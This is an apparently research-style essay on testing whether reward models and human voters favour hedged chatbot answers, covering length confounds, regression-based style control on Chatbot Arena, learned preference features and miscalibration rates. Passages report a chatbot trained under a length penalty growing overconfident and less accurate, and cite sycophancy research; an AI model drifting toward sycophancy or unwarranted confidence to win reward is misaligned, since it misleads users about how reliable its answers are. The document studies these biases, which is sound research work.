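Using several kinds of padding is better than searching for a perfect one. If the hedged answer outscores each padded version of the direct answer (the lead-in, the extra fact and the repetition), extra length is an unlikely explanation. If it beats the repetition but loses to the extra fact, the reward model may score nine words of hedging above nine useless words and below nine informative ones. That result would still be useful, because a chatbot in training can fill the space in any of these ways.

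### Filtering by length, and varying the dose

Researchers with a large collection of answer pairs can discard those whose lengths differ too much. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, then used it to select answers. An LLM judge preferred these answers to ones selected by an ordinary reward model. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers kept only pairs that differed by at most three tokens. The answers selected by the new reward model still won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time in three settings.

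The filter left 100 to 250 pairs per setting from about 3,000 prompts. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 6 points with 250 pairs and about 10 with 100. The 52% win rate is therefore compatible with no preference, and the 58% might be too if it came from a setting with close to 100 pairs.

For hedging, the filter would also change which hedges the test covers. "I think slavery was probably wrong" adds three words and would usually fall within a three-token limit. The caveat, disclaimer and both-sides framing each add eight or nine words, so the filter would remove them. A study that applied it to pairs like these would test only the mildest hedges, and its conclusion might not hold for the others.

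A looser filter keeps more pairs but controls length less tightly. Liang and colleagues allowed a 15% difference in their length-matched image descriptions, which is about nine words in a 62-word answer, enough for a disclaimer. Hu and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word band. This reduced the detailed answers' win rate from 65.8% to 55.4%, removing about two-thirds of their lead over 50%. Such bands are useful for comparing chatbots that write at very different lengths, but they would do little to control for length in a test of single hedges.

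Adding hedges in several doses gives more information than one comparison. A researcher might write versions with one, two and three hedges, then pad the direct answer to match each. In this invented example, every hedge adds nine words:

| Words added | Padded direct answer | Hedged answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 2.05 | 2.15 | +0.10 |
| 18 | 2.10 | 2.20 | +0.10 |
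| 27 | 2.15 | 2.10 | −0.05 |

The padded answers' scores rise by 0.05 for every nine words added. Beyond that length effect, the first hedge adds 0.10, the second adds nothing, and the third lowers the score by 0.15. Someone who tested only answers with three hedges would conclude that this reward model slightly penalises hedging, even though it rewards a single hedge.

Answers with different numbers of hedges are hard to keep comparable. A second hedge usually expresses more doubt than the first, and three hedges before the verdict delay it by 27 words. Without the scores for the padded answers, a steady rise in the hedged answers' scores could reflect a preference for either hedges or length, because both increase together.

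### A two-by-two design

The most informative small test varies hedging and length separately. It requires four versions of each answer: direct and short, direct and long, hedged and short, hedged and long. Suppose their average scores are:

| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Hedged | 1.9 | 2.3 | +0.4 |
| Effect of hedging | −0.1 | −0.1 | |

Adding a hedge to the short direct answer raises its score from 2.0 to 2.3, which a researcher would report as a hedging bonus of 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference gives the hedged answer a 57% chance of winning. At equal length, however, the hedge lowers the score by 0.1 and the hedged answer's chance of winning is just under 48%, so the apparent bonus comes entirely from the extra words.

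The error is reversed when a reward model penalises length. Suppose the direct answer scores 2.0 when short and 1.6 when long, and the hedged answer scores 2.1 and 1.7. Comparing the long hedged answer with the short direct one gives 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.3, an apparent penalty for hedging, even though the hedge raises the score by 0.1 at either length. Length may have contributed to the penalties that Fein and colleagues found for the prefix "I'm not entirely sure", since several of their reward models penalised verbosity. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Leng and colleagues also found a penalty for low confidence when answers had the same number of words.

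The effect of a hedge can also depend on the length of the answer, which statisticians call an interaction:

| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Hedged | 1.7 | 2.5 | +0.8 |
| Effect of hedging | −0.3 | +0.1 | |

The average effect of hedging is still −0.1, but hedging lowers this reward model's score by 0.3 for short answers and raises it by 0.1 for long ones. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 0.1 − (−0.3), or 0.4. This pattern is plausible because a hedge makes up more of a short answer. A test on one-line answers would then give the wrong prediction for a chatbot that writes several paragraphs.

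The four versions are easy to write when the hedge is an epistemic marker such as "seems". The short pair opens with "Slavery was wrong" and "Slavery seems wrong", and the long pair adds the nine-word lead-in to both. All four give the same reasons, and the short versions are 62 words each and the long ones 71.

A both-sides framing adds words, so every version has to be nine words longer. The short hedged version has the framing plus 71 words, and the short direct version has a lead-in as padding plus 71 words. The long versions add the same further sentence to each. This keeps the reasons equal without cutting anything, but the test now measures the effect of hedging relative to the lead-in, which may have side effects of its own. Repeating the test with other padding would show how much the choice matters.

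The researcher should calculate the differences within each set of four before averaging them. This removes differences between prompts and shows whether a small average results from large effects in opposite directions.

### Total and direct effects

Controlling for length isn't always right, because a chatbot that learns to add caveats will write longer answers, and the reward model will score them without adjusting for length. The *total effect* of a hedge includes the effect of the words it adds, while the *direct effect* is its effect with length held equal.

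Let $r(w, \ell)$ be the average score of answers of length $\ell$, with $w = 1$ for hedged answers and $w = 0$ for direct ones. If direct answers naturally have length $\ell_0$ and adding the hedge increases this to $\ell_1$, then

$$\underbrace{r(1,\ell_1) - r(0,\ell_0)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{r(1,\ell_1) - r(0,\ell_1)}_{\text{direct effect at } \ell_1} + \underbrace{r(0,\ell_1) - r(0,\ell_0)}_{\text{effect of length}}$$

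In the first two-by-two table, the total effect of hedging is 2.3 − 2.0, or +0.3, which is the sum of a direct effect of −0.1 and a length effect of +0.4. Both +0.3 and −0.1 are correct measures of hedging's effect, the first including the change in length and the second holding length fixed.

When hedging and length interact, the split between the direct effect and the length effect depends on the answer length at which we measure the direct effect. The total effect in the second table is +0.5. If we measure the direct effect in long answers, it is +0.1 and length contributes +0.4. If we measure it in short answers, it is −0.3 and length contributes +0.8. A single "length-controlled" effect could therefore have either sign, so a report should state the answer length used for the comparison.

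The total effect of a hedge on the reward score includes the effect of the words the hedge adds, but not the effect of other differences in length. Suppose the hedged answers in a collection are 30 words longer than the direct ones, but the hedges account for only nine of those words. A researcher should control for the other 21, which might be examples or background that careful writers also tend to include. The nine should stay in the total effect, because a chatbot can't add the hedge without them.

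The total effect predicts whether adding a hedge to a chatbot's current answers will raise their scores. If the chatbot produces only short direct answers and longer hedged ones, best-of-n selection using the scores in the first table will return the hedged ones. Reinforcement learning would also push the chatbot toward hedged answers.

The prediction changes if the chatbot can also write long direct answers, which have the highest score in that table, 2.4. With all four kinds of answer among the candidates, best-of-n would return the long direct one. Hedging raises the score in this example because it adds length, and the chatbot may find a higher-scoring way to add length. The direct effect of hedging is therefore useful for prediction too when a chatbot can lengthen its answers in several ways.

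The direct effect also shows what a developer needs to fix. For the reward model in the first table, removing the reward for length would turn the hedging bonus into a small penalty. If the direct effect were +0.3 and length had no effect, the same correction would leave the hedging bonus at +0.3.

### What a length correction might do to hedging

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward model's score, such as a preference for length, can push a chatbot towards another. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for every token in the answer. They ran the training four times with each of three penalty sizes.

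| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Average stated confidence | Accuracy on trivia questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot also became slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, where it has to produce an answer rather than choose one from a list. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

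Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points, and falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. The accuracy estimate for the largest penalty is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised verbose solutions in the mathematics test, so the experiment is closer to overcorrecting for length than to cancelling an existing preference for it.

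Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging. They didn't measure hedging in the chatbot's prose, since their confidence figures are probabilities that the chatbot gave when asked. Still, the size of the penalty makes the argument plausible. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a nine-token disclaimer lowers the score by 0.72 points. If the disclaimer has no other effect on the score, the direct answer has a 67% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. A one-token "probably" lowers the score by only 0.08. A length penalty might therefore eliminate disclaimers and both-sides framings but have little effect on short hedges like "probably", though nobody has tested this.

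Hedging can fall even if a correction leaves the reward for hedging itself unchanged. In a simplified model that Lamparth and colleagues use for a proof, an answer has three features, and the reward is their sum. Suppose the first is length, the second is hedging and the third is true quality, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Training shifts the chatbot towards whatever earns reward, and correlated features move along with it. If $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between length and hedging in the starting chatbot's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that chatbot, removing the reward for length changes the average amount of hedging by

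$$-\frac{\rho_{12}}{\beta}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and $\beta = 2$, hedging falls by a quarter of a standard deviation relative to training without the correction. The reward for length had been raising hedging indirectly, because longer answers tended to be more hedged. By the same formula, removing the reward for length lowers true quality if longer answers tend to be better and raises it if they tend to be worse.

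The correlation in the formula depends on the chatbot, so a test on a fixed set of answers can't show what training will do. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting chatbot. All measurements on the test data are identical across the cases, even measurements that use each answer's true quality. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but shifts another bias in the second, lowers quality by shifting a bias in the third, and lowers quality without shifting any bias in the fourth.

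A correction can also look successful on pooled data and fail within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve to score as a function of length, then subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before. A hedging test run after such a correction could find a new penalty on hedged answers that comes from their length.

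Length corrections could affect which moral verdict a chatbot gives. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom other users of a Reddit advice forum had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the chatbot and the prompt. A reward for brevity might therefore favour telling people they did nothing wrong. The length penalty in the training experiment didn't produce a statistically significant change in how often the chatbot abandoned its answers under pressure, but that test used factual questions with pushback from the user and didn't measure whether the chatbot endorsed people's behaviour.

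A developer who corrects a reward model for length should therefore check hedging in answers that the corrected model selects or trains a chatbot to write. Counting hedges per answer is not enough, because shorter answers contain fewer hedges even if the chatbot hedges at the same rate per word. In the experiment, for example, answers became 17% shorter, so the count would fall by about 17% at the same rate. Counting each kind of hedge both per answer and per hundred words would show whether the chatbot had become more direct or only briefer. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none had measured how much confidence the resulting chatbots expressed.

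## Regressions on human votes, from Chatbot Arena's style control to hedging features

The two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote come from different, unnamed chatbots and differ in many ways, including content, length and layout. Style control uses a regression to adjust for some of these differences.

Chatbot Arena has described two style adjustments in detail, and neither includes hedging. Hedging would be easy to add, though. A 2026 study used software to find features in several collections of human preferences, and a number of those features resemble hedges.

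### Style control step by step

The Bradley-Terry model can score chatbots as well as single answers. Each chatbot gets one coefficient, $\beta$, and the difference $\beta_A - \beta_B$ replaces the difference between two reward scores.

To estimate the coefficients, an analyst makes one row of data per vote, with 1 in the column for the left-hand chatbot, −1 in the column for the right-hand one and 0 everywhere else. A logistic regression then finds the coefficients that best fit the votes. The regression minimises the same loss as reward-model training, but it gives each chatbot a single score for all its answers, while a reward model scores each answer separately.

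LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the regression: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 Z_1 + \gamma_2 Z_2 + \gamma_3 Z_3 + \gamma_4 Z_4)}}$$

Each $Z$ measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and its coefficient $\gamma$, which is the same for all chatbots, measures how strongly that difference predicts votes.

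LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, measures each difference as a proportion. For length, it uses

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises these differences to make the coefficients comparable. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers.

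Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.41 between their coefficients. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, so if A's answers are always one unit longer, length accounts for 0.249 of that difference. The remaining 0.16 gives A a 54% chance of winning at equal length.

Style control changed several rankings considerably. The table shows some chatbots' overall ranks in August 2024, when many of them were tied.

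| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A model's rank depends heavily on which features the regression controls for. Gemini 1.5 Pro moves up when LMSYS controls for length, down when it controls for formatting, and stays where it was when it controls for both. Claude 3 Opus gains eight places from the formatting control alone but only six from both.

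The style coefficients also depend on which other features are in the regression:

| Features added | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. A regression that included hedging but left out length would have the same problem, because hedges add words.

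LMSYS calls its analysis observational and warns that length may correlate with better content. When a question requires reasoning, for example, an answer that works through the steps will be longer and more often right. Part of the length coefficient then reflects the quality of the reasoning, and style control removes credit the chatbot deserved.

### Tone, and the leaderboard since 2024

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the regression. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's tone into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive", with instructions to ignore what the user wrote.

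The length coefficient in the logistic regression was 0.2381, so each additional unit of relative length multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.2381}$, or about 1.27. In an otherwise even match, one extra unit raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio per unit | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 1.27 | 55.9% |
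| Headers | 0.0290 | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 0.97 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 0.96 | 48.9% |

Length again matters far more than the other features, but one hedge adds little length. The both-sides version of the slavery answer has 71 words and the direct verdict has 62, which gives a length difference of 0.07 before normalising. If the standard deviation were 0.25 (an invented figure), the normalised difference would be 0.27, and the extra length would raise the chance of winning to just under 52%.

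The researchers also report unadjusted win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but they may have come from better chatbots, a weakness shared by the naive comparisons that RATE replaces. Surprisingly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from prompts like "Roast me", where users want abuse. Hedging could likewise win votes on some prompts and lose them on others.

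The neutral class covers calm, factual and straightforward answers, so it can't be used to measure hedging. "Slavery was wrong" and "People have taken different views of this question, but slavery was wrong" could both belong to it. Chen and colleagues also warn that their analysis is observational, and that positive answers may simply be better.

The site still uses regressions of this kind. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the leaderboard for chatbots with web search went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. A style-controlled table for text is still available in 2026, but the downloadable version can fall behind the website. A member of staff added Gemini 3.5 Flash by hand after the user andreferretti pointed out that it was missing.

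In May 2026, Arena added one feature to correct for each of two new biases. It had begun to turn some conversations with one chatbot into battles between two, and the votes in these battles favoured the left-hand answer and chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. A hedging feature would work the same way, but the changelog, which runs to 26 October 2026, doesn't list one. LMSYS makes the closest suggestion, naming words associated with refusals as a possible style feature.

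Length-controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024) uses a related method. It fits a regression to an LLM judge's choices between each chatbot and a fixed baseline, then predicts the win rate at equal length. It divides the raw difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large differences. Nine extra words therefore count the same in a short answer as in a long one, whereas Arena's proportional measure gives them much less weight in the long one. The regression doesn't include hedging, and if it did, the coefficient would describe the LLM judge's preferences rather than those of human voters.

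Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, launched in 2025, ranks chatbots by human preferences and can show separate results by user traits such as age or education. Votes like these could show whether some groups dislike hedging more than others.

### Adding a hedging feature

To add hedging to the regression, a researcher has to measure it in every answer. An LLM judge is better for this than a list of hedge words, which would miss most disclaimers and both-sides framings. The judge should label one answer at a time, without seeing the vote, and record evasions separately from hedges.

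Arena's proportional difference doesn't suit hedges, because many answers contain none. If one answer has a single hedge and the other has none, the formula gives (1 − 0)/(1 + 0), or 1. With ten hedges against none, it also gives 1. When neither answer has a hedge, the formula divides zero by zero. A simpler feature, $H$, equals 1 if only answer A is hedged, −1 if only answer B is hedged, and 0 otherwise. The regression is then

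$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_L L + \gamma_F F + \gamma_E E + \gamma_H H$$

$L$ is the difference in length, $F$ stands for the formatting features, and $E$ marks evasions the way $H$ marks hedges. If $\gamma_H$ were 0.2, a hedged answer would have a 55% chance of winning an otherwise even match. Because the regression includes length, $\gamma_H$ estimates the direct effect of hedging rather than the total effect.

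The chatbot coefficients absorb each chatbot's usual amount of hedging. If one chatbot hedged every answer and another never did, the regression couldn't separate the effect of hedging from the effects of other differences between them. The estimate of $\gamma_H$ therefore comes mainly from chatbots that hedge some answers and not others. This prevents bias from better chatbots hedging more, but not from a chatbot hedging mostly on questions that are hard for it. Those answers will be wrong more often, so hedging will appear to lose votes even if voters don't mind it.

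The regression needs separate features for formatting because chatbots often set out caveats as lists. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a general *format bias*: human labellers, GPT-4 and several open reward models all favoured features like lists, bold text and emojis. Suppose that 60% of answers with a both-sides framing contain lists, compared with 20% of direct answers, and that a list raises the log-odds of winning by 0.4. If the regression leaves out lists, both-sides framing will appear to raise the log-odds by about (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.4, or 0.16, even if voters don't care about it. That would raise an even chance of winning to 54%.

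For moral verdicts, the regression also needs a term for the type of question, because hedging might gain a chatbot votes on tax advice but lose it votes on whether slavery was wrong. Let $S$ equal 1 for a settled moral question and 0 for any other prompt. Adding $\delta H S$ to the formula changes the coefficient on hedging from $\gamma_H$ to $\gamma_H + \delta$ for settled moral questions.

The main practical obstacle may be a shortage of suitable votes. In fairly even matches where exactly one answer is hedged, the standard error of the hedging coefficient is at least about $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of such votes. For an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.2, a study needs about 800 votes, and for 0.1 it needs about 3,100. If the other features explain half the variation in hedging, the required number of votes doubles. Arena collects plenty of votes, but probably few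 concern settled moral questions on which one chatbot hedged and the other didn't.

The same regression works with reward scores in place of votes:

$$r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B) = \beta'_A - \beta'_B + \gamma'_L L + \gamma'_F F + \gamma'_E E + \gamma'_H H + \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is now a number rather than a win or a loss, so ordinary linear regression is enough. The term $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score difference that the features don't explain. Taking the difference also removes any constant that the reward model adds for the prompt. Score differences are log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model, so $\gamma'_H$ is in principle on the same scale as $\gamma_H$. In practice, some reward models give much more extreme scores than others, so a researcher should rescale the differences to predict the votes as well as possible before comparing the two coefficients.

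Running both regressions on the same pairs lets us compare their hedging coefficients directly. If the coefficient is −0.1 with votes and −0.4 with rescaled scores, the reward model penalises hedged answers more than these voters do. The regressions share many confounds, but the reward model may respond to them differently from the voters, so the comparison can't show that the hedges themselves cause the difference.

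### Features learned from the data

Researchers ran regressions on chosen features before style control was introduced. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a language model label pairs of answers on a fixed list of features, then used the labels to predict which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's existing beliefs was among the strongest predictors. This method can only detect preferences for features the researchers thought to list.

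In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find the features. They turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from an average of four active features out of 32. A feature's value is positive if the feature is more present in answer A and negative if it is more present in answer B.

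At this stage a feature is only a number. To name it, GPT-5 looked at five pairs with large values and described how the answers differed. A smaller model then used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the labels correlated with its values.

Finally, they ran a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

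Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The researchers used a version of this regression that includes only the sign of $z_j$ to calculate how much the feature changes the win rate at equal length.

They applied the method to seven collections after removing questions with objectively correct answers. HH-RLHF contains the crowdworkers' choices from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people discussed their values with chatbots, and PRISM encouraged controversial topics such as abortion and religion. The Reddit data compares comments by their upvotes, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on harmful requests. The table lists the features closest to hedging and, for comparison, PRISM's two features about tone and firm opinions.

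| Collection | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Leaves out both sides' arguments | 0 | 12% |
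| PRISM | Doesn't mention being an AI | +8 | 15% |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Arena | Says it is an AI without opinions or experiences | −3 | 10% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's situation | +1 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedging and tentative language | +3 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |

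Each change is answer A's win rate when A has more of the feature minus its win rate when B has more. Because the researchers assigned the labels A and B at random, a change of −14 points means that answers with more of the feature win about 43% of the time and their opponents about 57%, not that their win rate falls from 50% to 36%. The −21 for cautious framing on Arena likewise means a win rate of about 39.5%.

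Only 7 of the 22 features on Arena and 7 of the 16 in PKU-SafeRLHF were statistically significant, so the smallest changes, such as the −3 for the AI disclaimer and the +3 for tentative language, may be noise.

Most of the larger changes go against hedging, as in most of the tests with fixed phrases, but PRISM is more complicated. Its participants disliked answers that asserted firm opinions, and disliked answers that declined to give an opinion even more. Movva and colleagues conclude that these people wanted chatbots to engage with the topic in a balanced way and present multiple viewpoints, citing the fact that a neutral tone and neutral discussions of religion each raised the win rate by 9 points. However, the feature that most directly describes both-sides framing had no effect. An answer can sound neutral without setting out opposing arguments, so I read PRISM as evidence about tone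 more than about both-sides framing.

The method captures preferences in some datasets much better than in others. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from the learned features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The listed features therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from the HH-RLHF choices, and some of what they miss could concern hedging.

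### Hedges mixed with evasions

The feature with the −14 in HH-RLHF covers both answers that express uncertainty and answers that deflect. "Slavery was probably wrong" and "I don't know what you mean" could both score highly on it, although only the first gives a verdict. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they again found a feature that combined deflecting with expressing confusion or ignorance. The two behaviours seem to occur together in the data, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

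A feature that combines hedges and evasions can give the wrong sign for hedging. Suppose 70% of the answers with the feature are hedged verdicts, which win 54% of the time, and the other 30% are evasions, which win 10% of the time. The overall win rate is 0.7 × 54% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 41%, so the feature appears to lose votes even though people slightly prefer the hedged verdicts. Labeling hedges and evasions separately, as in the regression with $E$ and $H$, would reveal that preference.

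Arena's cautious framing feature has a similar problem, because it includes disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing views to other people, all of which are common in answers that avoid a request. Refusals had the largest effect on Arena, at −31 points, and each reported win-rate change comes from a regression that controls only for length. The −21 for cautious framing could therefore include part of the penalty for refusing. Movva and colleagues found that the effect of another feature, avoiding sexual content, remained after they controlled for refusals and after they removed pairs with an explicit refusal. They don't report the same check for cautious framing.

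Their regressions also don't control for formatting. Headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate on Arena by 19 points. If cautious answers tend to be plain paragraphs, some of their losses may come from the layout. Putting all the features into one regression would help, but when two features nearly always occur together, the data contain too few exceptions to show which one matters.

A more serious problem is that these regressions don't control for which verdict an answer gives. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, which could take different positions on the same question. Someone who votes against a firm opinion on abortion may dislike the opinion rather than its firmness. The same person might well prefer a firm answer on slavery, where almost everyone shares the verdict. The −8 for definitive opinions is therefore weak evidence of how people judge firm answers to settled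 moral questions.

A feature's win rate can also mislead because it may reflect whether the feature was relevant to the prompt. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest this was because the answers talked about the environment when people had asked for outfit ideas or help with building a website. A disclaimer could likewise lose votes when the user hadn't asked for the chatbot's opinion, and do better when they had.

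Averages can also hide disagreements between people. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists had the largest negative effect of any feature, at −48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. An average effect of zero for hedging could likewise come from people who don't care about it or from two groups with opposite preferences. With enough votes from each person, a regression can estimate a coefficient for each of them and how much the coefficients vary.

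### From votes to reward scores

Movva and colleagues note that their features may not cause people's choices, but that a model can learn from the features either way. If labellers reject evasive answers and those answers are full of "I'm not sure", a reward model may learn to penalise the phrase itself, even in an answer that gives a clear verdict. They see this risk in HH-RLHF, where a model could learn to avoid all uncertainty rather than to help where it can. The correlations are therefore relevant to testing reward models, even if they misrepresent what people want.

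A correlation in the votes doesn't show that a particular reward model has learned it. Developers mix datasets with conflicting preferences, and the reward model may learn some other feature that predicts the same choices. One experiment in the paper tests the connection for refusals. The researchers trained a small reward model on Arena's votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature and trained the model again. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, while its results on the rest of the benchmark hardly changed.

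A researcher could run the same experiment for hedging by finding preference pairs in which one answer hedges its verdict and the other states it directly, swapping the labels on those pairs and retraining the reward model. The outcome measure would be cleaner, because the original and retrained models would both score the slavery answers, whose wording differs only in the hedge. If the gap between the hedged and direct answers' scores changed, the labels on those pairs would have influenced how the reward model scores hedges. As a control, the researcher should separately retrain the model after swapping the labels on an equal number of random pairs, since any swap adds noise to the training data and could shrink the gap.

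## Deciding whether a measured preference is a mistake

A reward model may be right to score a hedged answer higher, because readers may prefer the hedge or the question may call for it. To check, a tester can compare the scores with people's choices between the same answers, or with whether a correct answer to the question warrants a hedge. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* applied both standards to reward models in general, using 16,038 human preference labels and the correctness of sampled answers. The two standards can give different results for hedging, because people sometimes like hedges that the question doesn't need.

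### What people choose

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on five features of chatbot answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewriting to produce pairs in which the altered answer shows more of the feature.

Three people judged each pair, choosing one answer or a tie, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the researchers recruited 300 participants per study from the United States and the United Kingdom and required them to justify each choice in writing.

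Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores the altered answer in pair $i$ higher and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority chose the altered answer and 0 otherwise. With $N$ pairs, the two measures are

$$\text{skew rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

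A skew rate means little without the human figure. Suppose a reward model prefers the hedged answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and people also choose it in 60. The preference is harmless by this standard if those are the same 60 pairs, but they might not be:

| Both prefer the hedged answer | Both prefer the direct answer | They disagree | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs | 40 pairs | 0 pairs | 0% |
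| 36 pairs | 16 pairs | 48 pairs | 48% |
| 20 pairs | 0 pairs | 80 pairs | 80% |

The middle row shows the result to expect if the reward model's choices are unrelated to people's. All three rows have the same two skew rates, so a tester also needs the miscalibration rate to tell them apart.

In the real data, structure comes close to the first row. The four reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, the largest skew the paper reports, but people also preferred it, and the miscalibration rate was only 12.6%. A tester who looked only at the skew would have singled out structure, the feature on which the reward models agreed with people most.

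### Vagueness, the nearest feature to hedging

On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. They preferred the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. The paper plots the human rate but doesn't give the number. The average gap across the five features implies that people chose the vaguer answer in roughly 10–25% of pairs. At those rates, two unrelated sets of choices would differ on about 55–58% of pairs, so the reward models may have agreed with people little more often than chance.

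The human judgments in this comparison are unusual because they came from three of the paper's authors. The questions concerned research on language processing, and ordinary participants couldn't easily have judged the answers. The three judges knew what the study was about and could probably tell which answer in each pair was meant to be vague. The paper also used research questions because they need precise, detailed answers, and people may tolerate vagueness better in answers to other kinds of questions.

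Vagueness also differs from hedging, which limits what the result can show about hedged answers. A vague answer loses content. One of the paper's examples replaces the claim that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" with the claim that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", which expresses no doubt but says less. A hedged answer can keep every reason in the direct answer and add "I think" to the front, so people who dislike the lost detail in a vague answer might not mind the hedge.

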